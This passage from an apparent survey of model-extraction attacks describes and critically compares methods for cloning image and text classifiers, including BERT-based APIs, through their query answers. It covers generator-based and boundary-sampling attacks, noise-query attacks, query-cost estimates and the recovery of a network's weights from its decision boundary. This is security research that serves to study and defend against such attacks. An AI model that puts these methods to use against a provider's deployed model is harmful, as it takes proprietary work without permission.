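The earlier victim has the score x1 + 2·x2 − 2, and the half-trained surrogate has the score x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1. Their disagreement is |1.5·x2 − 1|, which is 0.5 at (1,1), and its true gradient there is (0, 1.5). A step of 0.001 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the disagreement to 0.5012, a slope of 1.2. Multiplying this slope by the dimension d = 2 and by the direction gives the gradient estimate (1.44, 1.92). The same calculation for the direction (0.6, −0.8) gives (−1.44, 1.92). The average of the two estimates is (0, 1.92), which points the right way but is slightly too long.

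Each estimate takes m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each of the m directions. Changing every input value separately would give a more accurate gradient, but would take 3,073 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. Estimating the effect of the generator's weights directly would take even more queries, since there can be millions of weights. The attacker doesn't need to do this, because the generator is their own network and they can calculate exactly how its weights affect the image.

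In each round of MAZE, the attacker updates the generator once and the surrogate five times. The generator update queries each image once unchanged and once shifted in each of ten directions. With 128 images per update, a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, of which only 31% provide new answers for training the surrogate. DFME uses one direction instead of ten, which raises that share to 71%.

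A single random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to the true gradient. It is still useful because the sign of the slope along it shows which way to move. When Truong and colleagues reversed the sign at random half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never passed 20%. With the correct signs, it reached 85% after about 10 million queries using one direction and 20 million using ten. Kariyappa and colleagues found that ten directions worked better than one on CIFAR-10, but that one was best for two easier datasets. The papers' different loss functions might explain why their CIFAR-10 results disagree.

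Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with the victim's exact gradient, which a real attacker wouldn't have. This improved the surrogates' accuracy by only 3.8% on average, so errors in MAZE's gradient estimates don't seem to be the main limit on the attack.

MAZE reported 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, against a victim that was 92.3% accurate. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this, and reached only 45.6% when they ran MAZE on their own victim. They say the MAZE team declined to share its code, so differences in implementation could explain the gap. Their rerun on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, reached 91.1%, much closer to MAZE's reported 94.3%.

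Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that their query counts leave out the queries used to tune the attack, and that the attack's accuracy can be sensitive to its settings. An attacker who doesn't know good settings in advance might need several full runs.

### When the victim returns only labels

Finite differences fail when the victim returns only hard labels. A step of 0.001 changes the label only if the image is almost exactly on the victim's boundary. Otherwise both queries return the same label, and any change in disagreement comes from the surrogate's output, which the attacker could have calculated without querying the victim. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would cause a similar problem, since such a small step rarely changes the second decimal.

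Sanyal and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the victim out of the generator's training. In their attack, DFMS-HL, the generator is trained to make images that a third network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from a reference set, and that the surrogate assigns evenly across the classes. Generator updates therefore use no queries, and the attacker can use the whole query budget to get labels for the surrogate. However, this training doesn't reward disagreement between the surrogate and the victim, so DFMS-HL doesn't search for the surrogate's errors as DFME and MAZE do.

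When the attacker has no photographs, the reference set consists of 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that this "breaks the truly data-free setting". This seems harsh, since a short program can draw the shapes without any real image. But the choice of reference set does matter, as replacing the shapes with photographs from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.5% to 92.1%.

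Other attacks also use surrogates to guide the generator. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes one, DisGUIDE, that trains the generator on differences between several surrogates' predictions. This method resembles Jindal and colleagues' ensemble scores, but it works on generated images. Another attack, IDEAL, queries the generated images the surrogate is most confident about. DFHL-RS does nearly the opposite. According to Wang and Luan, it generates high-entropy images near decision boundaries, then reuses them to save queries.

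### Preventing collapse onto a few classes

The basic objective doesn't require the generator to produce varied images. If one kind of image produces a large disagreement, the generator may turn almost every z into that kind of image, a failure known as mode collapse. Mode collapse is especially damaging with hard labels because they give no probabilities for the other classes. If the generator never makes an image that the victim labels "ship", the surrogate gets no examples of ships.

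DFMS-HL discourages collapse with a class-diversity loss:

class-diversity loss = Σ αⱼ·log(αⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the average probability that the surrogate gives to class j over a batch of images. The loss is lowest when all the averages are equal. With two classes, "dog" and "ship", if the surrogate confidently labels every image "dog", the averages are 1 and 0 and the loss is 0. If it confidently labels half the images "dog" and half "ship", both averages are 0.5 and the loss is −0.69.

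A batch in which the surrogate gives every image a 50% chance of each class also scores −0.69, so minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee clear examples of either class. The loss also relies on the surrogate, which may misjudge the victim's labels early on. Still, in Sanyal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adding the loss changed the spread of generated images over the classes from uneven to nearly even and raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

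DisGUIDE also combines disagreement with class diversity, according to *MisGUIDE* (2024), and *CaBaGe* proposes an ensemble of generators balanced across classes. But class balance alone isn't enough to produce an accurate clone when there are many classes. Against a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.5% accuracy, DFMS-HL's clone reached 43.6% when the reference set was the drawn shapes and 72.8% when it was CIFAR-10 photographs.

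### Evolving queries toward the boundary

BAM, which Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) present in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, uses no generator. It improves a population of images by repeated selection and random change. On CIFAR-10, the steps are:

1. Make 20,000 images of random noise.
2. Submit them all and store the victim's answers.
3. Keep the 6,000 images for which the victim's highest class probability is lowest.
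4. Make 20,000 new images by copying each of these three or four times and changing every pixel of each copy at random, by up to a tenth of the range that the pixel covers in the current population.
5. Return to step 2. After about 40 rounds, train a surrogate on all the stored answers.

Step 3 uses the least-confidence score, but calculates it from the victim's probabilities instead of the surrogate's. An inaccurate surrogate therefore can't misdirect the search, and the attacker doesn't need to train one until the end. The drawback is that the attacker must use a query on each image to learn whether it is near a boundary. The victim must also return at least its highest probability for each image, because hard labels can't be used to rank the images.

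The highest probability is lower where more classes meet, so later generations tend to move along a boundary toward those places.

Biton Dor and Mirsky tested three victim models: an 11-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet (an older image classifier) on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on 224 by 224 photographs of ten monkey species. The most accurate competing method was Black-Box Ripper, which evolves the inputs to a generator.

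| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 93.1% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Accuracy, BAM | 86.3% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy, Black-Box Ripper | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Queries, BAM | 0.62 million | 0.82 million | 1.41 million |
| Queries, Black-Box Ripper | 410 million | 604 million | 86 million |
| Transferability, BAM | 87.6% | 90.4% | 68.7% |
| Transferability, Black-Box Ripper | 44% | 86.6% | 49.7% |

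The BAM paper claims that its attack needs 10 to 600 times fewer queries than its rivals. Its figures give a range of 6.5 to 737, but every ratio above 20 comes from the comparison with Black-Box Ripper. DFME used 6.5 to 16 times as many queries as BAM. These ratios compare each attack's total query budget, not the number of queries it needed to reach a given accuracy. The rivals may also have been poorly tuned. DFME, run with its default settings, reached only 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 million queries, though Truong and colleagues had reached 85% on a different victim with about as many queries.

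The claim that BAM can need as few as 4.3 queries per victim training image depends entirely on the monkey photographs, since the ratios for the other datasets are 12.4 and 16.4. With 1.41 million queries, the reported ratio of 4.28 implies about 329,000 training photographs. The paper never states the size of this dataset, and 329,000 seems very large for pictures of ten species. With 50,000 photographs, the ratio would be 28.

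The claimed rise in transferability from 60% to 82% matches the averages over the three datasets, but the gain was 44 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, 19 on the monkey dataset and only 4 on CIFAR-10. With about a million queries on three other victims, BAM produced surrogates that were only 55% to 63% accurate, though they beat those of the best competing method by 3 to 8 points.

Biton Dor and Mirsky also tested, almost directly, whether queries should lie near the boundary. They ran BAM again with the same budget, but kept the images the victim was most confident about. Accuracy fell by 12 points on Fashion-MNIST, 5 on the monkey images and 1 on CIFAR-10. In the first few rounds, however, the high-confidence images worked better. This supports the idea that queries near the boundary become more useful as the surrogate improves.

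The small difference on CIFAR-10 is puzzling, because both versions start from noise, and Kariyappa and colleagues' surrogate learned nothing from it. Repeated selection and mutation may help even when they don't lead to the boundary, or AlexNet may be easier to copy using noise. Testing a version of BAM that selects images at random would help separate these explanations.

### Searching a pretrained image generator

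A new generator at first produces images close to noise, so an attacker may waste thousands of queries before the images become useful. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) avoids this by using Stable Diffusion v1.5, a publicly available image generator. It creates each image by decoding a latent vector, a list of 16,384 numbers that represents the image.

DiMEx searches for latent vectors that produce images the victim is uncertain about. To make the search manageable, it works with much shorter vectors, which a fixed random matrix expands into latent vectors. A statistical model predicts the entropy of the victim's answer for short vectors the attacker hasn't tried, and the attacker uses these predictions to choose the next one. The attacker then submits a cluster of slightly different images around that choice, records the answers, and updates the statistical model. After the search, the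 attacker trains the surrogate on all the answers.

Thesia and Suthar report that their method reaches 58% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim after 2,000 queries answered with probabilities, compared with 41% for Knockoff Nets, which submits real photographs, and 34% for DFME. After 100,000 queries, their method is only slightly ahead of DFME, at 88.5% to 87.8%.

Several details make these comparisons hard to trust. Thesia and Suthar also report results with hard labels, but a hard label has zero entropy for every query, so their search would have no signal to guide it. They report that DFME reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after only 100,000 hard labels, although Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million answers with probabilities to reach 85% accuracy. Their victim was different, but that seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold reduction in queries. At DFME's default settings, 2,000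 queries would also be enough for only one round of training.

DiMEx is data-free by the usual definition, since the attacker holds no real images and every query is synthetic. A stricter definition might exclude it, because it relies from the first query on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge number of photographs. Even a little real data can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In a variant of MAZE, using 100 of the victim's training images cut that number by a factor of 2 to 24.

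The distinction matters most when a victim classifies unusual images. Thesia and Suthar say that public data may not exist for medical or industrial classifiers, but they test DiMEx on house numbers, traffic signs, animals and everyday objects, which Stable Diffusion can probably draw already. Tests on medical scans would show whether the attack works without relevant data. A baseline that submits random Stable Diffusion images with the same query budget would also help, since much of the advantage may come from the pretrained generator rather than the search.

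### Comparing the query counts

All of these results are for CIFAR-10. The number in a ResNet's name counts its layers.

| Attack | Reported by | Answers | Queries | Victim and its accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 88.1% |
| MAZE, rerun | Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 45.6% |
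| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | Sanyal and colleagues | Hard labels | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.6% | 84.5% |
| DFMS-SL, drawn shapes | Sanyal and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.6% | 91.2% |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | Sanyal and colleagues | Hard labels | 8 million | AlexNet, 82.5% | 65.7% |
| BAM | Biton Dor and Mirsky | Probabilities | 0.82 million | AlexNet, 82.5% | 74.6% |
| DFME, rerun | Biton Dor and Mirsky | Probabilities | 10 million | AlexNet, 82.5% | 58% |
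| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | ResNet-20, 92.3% | 89.9% |
| DiMEx | Thesia and Suthar | Probabilities | 0.1 million | Pretrained ResNet-34 | 88.5% (agreement) |

The four rows from DFME to DFMS-SL, the version of Sanyal and colleagues' attack that uses probabilities, are reasonably comparable because they have similar victims and the same kind of surrogate. Three of them also have the same query budget and type of answer. DFMS-HL came within 4 points of DFME using hard labels and fewer than half as many queries.

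In the AlexNet rows, BAM and the DFME rerun share a victim and a surrogate design, but DFME might have done better with other settings. DFMS-HL had a smaller surrogate and received only hard labels, so scoring 9 points below BAM doesn't show that its queries were worse. The last two rows, for MAZE and DiMEx, can't be ranked against the others because their victims differ and DiMEx's figure measures agreement rather than accuracy.

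## What out-of-distribution queries reveal about in-distribution behaviour

Attackers can teach a surrogate to classify photographs by querying the victim with generated images that show nothing recognizable. It isn't obvious why this works, because training a classifier on photographs doesn't directly constrain how it labels random pixels. Jagielski and colleagues trained two clothing classifiers on the same pictures, and the two agreed on only 60% of random-pixel images. If a victim's labels for such images are mostly accidents of its training, an attacker who learns them might learn nothing about how it labels clothes.

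### Copying a digit classifier with random pixels

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tried to copy small image classifiers using only noise. They made 600,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel randomly black or white. In the first tenth of the images, every pixel had a 1% chance of being white, in the next tenth an 11% chance, and so on up to 91%. The victim returned soft labels, and the surrogate shared its architecture.

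| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Noise images in the victim's rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.03% | 95.93% | 198 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.79% | 81.18% | 272 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.16% | 75.31% | 12 |
| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 88.62% | 10.47% | 3,950 |

The digit surrogate was right on 96% of real digits without having seen one. The letter surrogate did no better than guessing.

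The number of answers doesn't explain the difference in the surrogates' accuracy. In all four cases, the network has about 1.2 million parameters, and 600,000 soft labels with nine independent numbers each give 5.4 million equations. Class balance doesn't explain the difference either. The clothing victim labelled only 12 of the noise images as sneakers, and its surrogate mistook most shoes for sandals, but the surrogate still reached 75%. The letter victim spread the noise most evenly over its classes. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's accuracy, as a share of the victim's, measures how complex a dataset is.

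Tests with other kinds of noise suggest that the attack works better when the queries resemble the real inputs. These tests repeated the digit attack with about a tenth as many images and less training. Pixels in random shades of grey gave 12% accuracy, and pixels that were black or white with equal chance gave 77%. Noise from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, gave the best result, 98%. It makes neighbouring pixels tend to match, so the images contain connected blobs of white, as handwriting does. This attack was more accurate than the original, so even noise can reflect some knowledge of the victim's task.

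Knowing the victim's architecture probably helped too. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), Zhang, Fang and Shi copied clothing classifiers by querying them with white noise. When the victim was a LeNet, a small image network, the surrogate reached 63% accuracy if it was also a LeNet, but only 24% or 25% if it had a different architecture.

### What soft labels reveal about missing classes

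Zhang and colleagues also submitted MNIST digits to a clothing classifier. The resulting surrogate correctly classified 66.7% of real clothing images, compared with 10% for guessing.

They attribute this to soft labels. A handwritten 1 isn't a garment, but the victim might give it a 50% chance of being trousers, and a longer 1 a 60% chance. The hard label would be "trousers" both times, but the probabilities show that greater length makes the victim's "trousers" score higher.

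The logistic regression victim with the score x1 + 2·x2 − 2 shows the same effect. Queries at (0,0), (−1,0) and (0,−1) all get the label "negative". Their log-odds are −2, −3 and −4, which are enough to calculate both weights and the bias. The attacker then knows where the "positive" region begins without having received a "positive" label.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far this holds in a neural network by removing whole classes from the attacker's clothing pictures. They then measured the surrogate's recall on the missing classes, which is the share of pictures from those classes that it labelled correctly. In a stricter version, they also removed every picture that the victim gave more than a 10% chance of belonging to a missing class.

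| Missing classes | Recall | Recall, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Trousers, ankle boots | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| T-shirts, trousers, ankle boots | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| Everything except shirts and bags | 68.7% | 16.9% |

A surrogate trained only on shirts and bags recognised over two thirds of the other garments. Most of this ability disappeared in the stricter version, so it probably came from ambiguous pictures, such as a shirt that the victim scored as a possible coat. The stricter version also left the attacker with fewer pictures, which may account for some of the drop.

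Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with hard labels, so they don't show how much the probabilities contributed.

### A boundary that continues outside the relevant region

Shafran and colleagues use a two-input classifier whose boundary is the line y = αx to explain why irrelevant queries are useful. Only inputs with x between 20 and 80 matter for its task. If α is 1, an attacker who locates the boundary at x = 10, outside that range, finds it at y = 10. The attacker can then calculate α and work out where the boundary lies inside the range, such as at y = 50 when x = 50.

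Now suppose that the owner replaces the boundary below x = 20 and above x = 80 with a new line on each side, leaving the relevant part between them unchanged. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so the attacker has five parameters to learn instead of one. Adding another line on each side brings the total to nine. If the boundary at x = 10 has moved to y = 30, an attacker who still assumes a single line through the origin will calculate that α is 3 and put the boundary at y = 150 when x = 50.

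According to Shafran and colleagues, the attacker needs at least 2, 6 and 10 data points for the three versions. These counts understate what the attacker needs, because they leave out the work of finding where one line ends and the next begins.

The extra lines matter only to an attacker who doesn't know which inputs are relevant. One who knew that x runs from 20 to 80 could query there and estimate only α. Shafran and colleagues assume that attackers lack this knowledge, but a company selling a classifier normally says what it is for. They also argue that an attacker who can reliably recognise relevant inputs has little left to steal, because the attacker either has labels for those inputs and could already classify, or needs only the labels from the victim. But labels may be the expensive part, since very few of the people who can recognise a chest X-ray can diagnose from one.

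Real networks probably fall between the one-line and nine-line versions. The same weights process every input, and Shafran and colleagues note that the standard training method tends to learn smooth boundaries before complicated ones. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to make a network add complicated boundaries where it has no data. Yet the 60% agreement on random pixels shows that independently trained networks don't extend their boundaries in the same way.

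### Nonsense text

Experiments on text show which answers to out-of-distribution queries carry over to in-distribution behaviour. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The attacker also started from BERT and submitted either strings of random words or text from Wikipedia.

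One victim model classified sentences as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). Another predicted whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). Random words were not enough for MNLI, so the attacker made the second "sentence" in each pair by replacing three words of the first. Real pairs often share many words, so this method builds in some knowledge of the task.

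| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |

The Wikipedia surrogates lost less than 1 point of accuracy when trained on hard labels instead of probabilities. Random-word queries failed completely on a third task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the victim itself was only 76% accurate.

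Krishna and colleagues then trained five victims to answer questions by picking out words from a passage, using the same data and varying only the random choices made in training. They compared the victims' answers using F1, a word-overlap score that is 100 when two answers are identical. Agreement was 90 F1 on real test questions, 53 on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, and 41 when both questions and passages were made of random words. Thesia and Suthar expect models to disagree more on synthetic images too, and propose a defence that flags queries on which several models disagree.

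The nonsense questions on which the five victims agreed most produced better surrogates than the same number of random or low-agreement questions. This is probably because an answer common to all five victims comes from their training data, while an answer that only one gives is an accident. The questions on which all five agreed were still nonsense to human readers, who gave the victims' exact answer to only 22% or 23% of them, compared with 77% of real questions.

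This seems to conflict with the results of Jindal and colleagues' policy, which beat random choice by choosing inputs on which an attacker's surrogates disagreed. Both can be right, because the ideal query would be one on which the surrogates still disagree but any well-trained victims would agree. An attacker can measure disagreement among surrogates, but usually has only one victim to query and so can't check whether others would agree with it.

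The surrogate trained to copy its victim's answers to random-word questions matched the victim better on real questions, which it had never seen, than on new random-word questions (78 F1 versus 51).

Pretraining seems to make it possible for a surrogate to learn from out-of-distribution queries. Krishna and colleagues also trained a surrogate that had pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model. It scored 80 F1 when trained on the victim's answers to real questions and 56 when trained on its answers to random words, a loss of 24 points. A surrogate built on BERT, which is pretrained, lost about half as much. Zhang and colleagues found that pretraining mattered even with relevant queries. A pretrained surrogate reached 78% accuracy using 10,000 pictures from the victim's own dataset of everyday objects, while one without pretraining reached 20%.

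### How far other queries can replace real data

Shafran and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from irrelevant queries when the attacker already has some relevant data. They gave each attacker a random share of the victim's training inputs, without labels, and let the victim answer with full probabilities. With no other queries, the surrogates reached these accuracies:

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNLI sentence pairs |
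|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then added queries from other sources until the total equalled the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the sources were random pixels, photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. They also tested DFME's generator, allowing it 20 million queries. An attacker with 1% of the training data gained up to 50 percentage points from the added queries, while an attacker with half of it gained at most 1.4.

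The second attacker had much less to gain because its surrogate, at 92.09%, was already only 3.45 points below the victim. The 1.4-point improvement therefore closed about 40% of the gap. The results still support the claim that additional queries help less as the attacker gets more real data, but the raw gains exaggerate the drop.

The type of irrelevant query also made a big difference. An attacker with 1% of the data, or 500 photographs, reached 47% by adding random pixels and 75% by adding images of house numbers. The 75% is only 4 points below the result for the attacker with 5,000 photographs and nothing else. Images of house numbers have edges, shadows and backgrounds like the photographs, although they contain no animals, ships or aeroplanes.

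An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that a little real data can matter more than the query policy. An attacker with 10,000 queries to a clothing classifier altered images before submitting them, using either settings that a program learned during the attack or random settings. With no real images, the learned settings gave 54.7% accuracy and the random ones 44.2%. Starting with 20 real pictures of clothing raised these to 75.2% and 72.7%.

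An attacker's prior knowledge can also come from a pretrained model. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that first trains the surrogate on pictures from an image generator. That surrogate was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the attacker queried the victim, which was about 93% accurate. After 200,000 queries the surrogate reached 87.9%, so querying the victim added only about 7 percentage points.

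The strongest evidence against Shafran and colleagues comes from E3, which reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 using 100,000 ImageNet photographs and none from CIFAR-10. Shafran and colleagues' surrogates scored lower even with half of the training data. Zhu and colleagues report that choosing the photographs by class name added only 0.37 points over choosing them at random, so the result doesn't depend on a clever selection method.

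ImageNet photographs are out-of-distribution only in a loose sense, because many of them show dogs, ships and trucks. But queries from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from the victim's, did only 1.2 points worse than the chosen ImageNet photographs. Good training and full probabilities can apparently make up for the lack of pictures of the right classes, but they may not when the mismatch is worse. Wang and Luan report a case where the victim was 85.7% accurate and its surrogate only 34.7%, even with soft labels.

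### The victim as a labelling oracle

If an attacker already has relevant inputs, the victim might add nothing beyond labels for them. Shafran and colleagues tested this by training surrogates on the same images, labelled with the victim's probabilities, the victim's hard labels, or the dataset's true labels. The surrogates were almost equally accurate. With 30% of the training data, they also learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that the victim is mainly a "labeling oracle", which does the same job as a human annotator.

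Probabilities did help attackers who had little real data and whose additional queries looked very different from it. With 1% of the data, replacing hard labels with probabilities raised accuracy from 26% to 47% when the additional queries were random pixels, and from 68% to 75% when they were house numbers. With 10% of the data and random pixels, the gain was only about 1 percentage point. This supports Zhang and colleagues' account, since probabilities matter most when the queries don't show the classes.

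One weakness of the main comparison is that the attacker submitted the victim's own training images. A large network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so the three kinds of label were probably almost identical. New photographs would be a better test, because the victim would be less certain about them and sometimes wrong. How the surrogate learns also matters. Zhu and colleagues got more out of the victim's probabilities by using a high temperature, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some of the information in those probabilities unused.

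The claim also covers only accuracy. Shafran and colleagues exclude fidelity because published attacks that aim for it need far more queries. But an attacker who wants to fool the victim, or infer who was in its training data, needs to know where that victim's boundary differs from the ideal one. True labels contain no information about a particular victim's mistakes, so this attacker can't replace queries to the victim with labels from a paid annotator.

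Querying the victim may not reveal many of its mistakes, as Oliynyk and colleagues found with photographs. In Krishna and colleagues' MNLI experiment, the surrogate trained on Wikipedia text was 77.8% accurate and agreed with the victim on 82.2% of test pairs. If it had copied the victim's mistakes as often as its correct answers, agreement would have exceeded accuracy by more than those 4.4 points.

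### Making irrelevant answers uninformative

Shafran and colleagues also built a victim that resembles the nine-parameter classifier, with normal answers to relevant queries and misleading ones elsewhere. For each query, it does the following:

1. It computes the original victim's probabilities, flattened by a temperature of 2.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, it returns the original victim's answer.
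3. Otherwise, it finds the closest of 50 reference points, five for each class, to the query. Each point has a wrong class assigned to it, and the victim returns realistic but invented probabilities for that class.

Similar queries mostly get the same wrong class, so the false boundaries look about as smooth as the real ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests, surrogates trained with added irrelevant queries fell to about the accuracy of surrogates trained only on the attackers' real data, or below it. The surrogates trained on house numbers also matched the false answers more often than chance, so they used some of their capacity on boundaries unrelated to the task.

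This shows that attackers depend on getting informative answers to irrelevant queries, but not that ordinary victims' answers to those queries are uninformative. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't reduce both the data and the number of queries it needs. This holds only if answers to irrelevant queries reveal little about the victim's behaviour on relevant inputs, and the researchers had to create that condition themselves.

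Creating it also damaged the victim. The method treats low confidence as a sign that a query is irrelevant, and many real photographs fail that test:

| Threshold | Real test photographs that get a false answer | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

At the 95% threshold, the victim was much less accurate than the surrogate trained on a tenth of the original victim's training data. Lower thresholds harmed the victim less but also had less effect on the attackers. Shafran and colleagues present the modified victim as an experiment, not a defence.

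Their estimate of how rarely a random query is relevant has a related problem, because it uses the flattened probabilities. They count an image as relevant if the victim gives one class a probability above 90%, and find that only one random image in ten million qualifies. With the victim's normal probabilities, 59% qualify, so confidence is evidently a poor measure of whether an image resembles a photograph.

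The method also worked less well on text. Random words and Wikipedia sentences contain many of the same common words as the real MNLI pairs, so the victim was confident about them too and often gave its original answer. Strings of random letters, like random pixels, helped attackers much less in the first place.

Krishna and colleagues tested a less artificial case, a question-answering victim whose training data had taught it to label some questions unanswerable. It gave this label to 97% of random-word questions, and the surrogate trained on them scored only 27 F1 on answerable questions, compared with the victim's 82. With Wikipedia passages, the victim labelled 79% of the questions unanswerable and the surrogate reached 68 F1. A victim can therefore give uninformative answers to nonsense without losing much of its usefulness, at least when its training data includes examples of what to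 reject. Some defences rely on this, including the one in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which assumes that attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution.

### What the queries cost

Irrelevant queries are often free to make, but the victim's owner may charge for the answers. For Shafran and colleagues, an attack saves money only if

n_a · (p_a + c_a) < n · (p + c)

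Here n is the number of inputs the owner labelled, p is the price of each label and c is the cost of collecting each input. The terms marked "a" are the same quantities for the attacker.

For DFME's attack on CIFAR-10, they set both collection costs to zero, so the limit of $0.00012 per answer is the $2,400 labelling bill divided by 20 million queries. (The $2,400 comes from Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, although the calculation attributes it to Google. Google's price was $2,000, which would lower the limit to $0.0001.)

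Whether the attack pays depends heavily on what the victim's owner charges per answer. At the $0.0001 that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for Amazon, 20 million answers cost $2,000 and the attack just about pays. Krishna and colleagues' estimates for Google's text services work out at about $0.001 per answer, which would make the same attack cost $20,000.

Later attacks need far fewer queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) presents MetaDFME, which reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million. Biton Dor and Mirsky's BAM, which seeks out the boundary, used 0.82 million. Applying the same $2,400 limit gives these break-even prices:

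| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Break-even price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20 million | 88.1% | $0.00012 |
| MetaDFME | 2 million | 75% | $0.0012 |
| BAM | 0.82 million | 74.6% | $0.0029 |
| Image generator | 0.2 million | 87.9% | $0.012 |
| E3 | 0.1 million | 94.4% | $0.024 |

At $0.001 per answer, E3 would cost $100, so it is an exception to Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that attackers face costs comparable to the owner's. These figures, however, exclude training and any failed attempts.

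Most of the other surrogates are less accurate than the victim model. Shafran and colleagues say that an attack succeeds only if the surrogate matches the victim's accuracy. By that standard, DFME fails regardless of what its queries cost. The attacker in their own example, who has 3,000 real photographs, also fails, since even 5,000 photographs produced a surrogate with only 79% accuracy.

Querying a text model can be a much better bargain. Krishna and colleagues estimate that their MNLI attack would cost $388 for 392,702 answers. At 4 cents each, the same number of human labels would cost about $15,700, and the actual price would probably be higher because comparing two sentences takes longer than labelling an image. The attacker would pay about a fortieth as much and collect no data, but the surrogate would be 76% accurate instead of 86%.

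## Recovering a network's weights from its decision boundary

The attacks on deep networks described so far train a surrogate on the victim's answers, and its boundary may differ from the victim's where the attacker has not queried. Other attacks calculate the victim's weights from the shape of its decision boundary. When they succeed, the surrogate is almost functionally equivalent to the victim, so the two agree on random pixels as well as on photographs. Many of the researchers developing these attacks are cryptographers. A neural network resembles a block cipher (a common type of encryption) in that it alternates secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones, and the network's weights correspond to the cipher's secret key.

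An attacker who works out the weights of a network's neurons can calculate every flat piece of its decision boundary, including pieces no query touched, because the same neurons produce all of them. Mapping the pieces one at a time would be infeasible, since a network with 64 hidden ReLU neurons has up to 2^64 combinations of neurons that are on and off, and each combination can tilt the boundary differently.

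### Why the boundary bends

A ReLU neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Within a region of input space where no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. The decision boundary lies where two classes have equal logits, so it is flat within each such region. Where a neuron switches, the linear function changes and the boundary usually bends.

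Suppose a victim model computes the score x2 − ReLU(x1) and returns "positive" when the score is above zero. It has one hidden neuron, with weights (1,0) and a bias of zero, while x2 goes straight to the output. To the left of x1 = 0, the neuron is off and the boundary is the line x2 = 0. To the right, the neuron is on and the boundary is the line x2 = x1, so the boundary bends at (0,0).

A normal is a direction at right angles to the boundary. The victim's two normals are (0,1) on the left and (−1,1) on the right, and they differ by (−1,0), which is −1 times the neuron's weight vector. The same relation holds at every bend that a first-layer neuron causes:

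v_on = v_off + β·w

Here v_on and v_off are the normals on the two sides of the bend, w is the neuron's weight vector, and β measures how strongly the neuron affects the difference between the two classes' logits at that point. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the earlier layers map w to a direction in the input space.

The attacker can't subtract one normal from the other, because the attacker can learn a normal's direction from labels but not its length. Scaled to length 1, the two normals are (0,1) and about (−0.71,0.71). They differ by (−0.71,−0.29), which is not a multiple of (1,0). The bend gives the attacker one point on the line x1 = 0, where the neuron switches, but one point isn't enough to determine the line.

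A second bend from the same neuron determines its weights and bias up to scale. Suppose the victim also returns a third class when the score is above 3. The boundary of this class is x2 = 3 + ReLU(x1), which bends at (0,3). The line through (0,0) and (0,3) is x1 = 0, so the neuron's weights must be a multiple of (1,0) and its bias zero.

An attacker who sees the logits has an easier task. At any height, the score stays constant as x1 increases to 0 and then starts to fall, so the attacker can detect the switch anywhere along the line x1 = 0. With hard labels, the attacker can detect it only where it bends the decision boundary.

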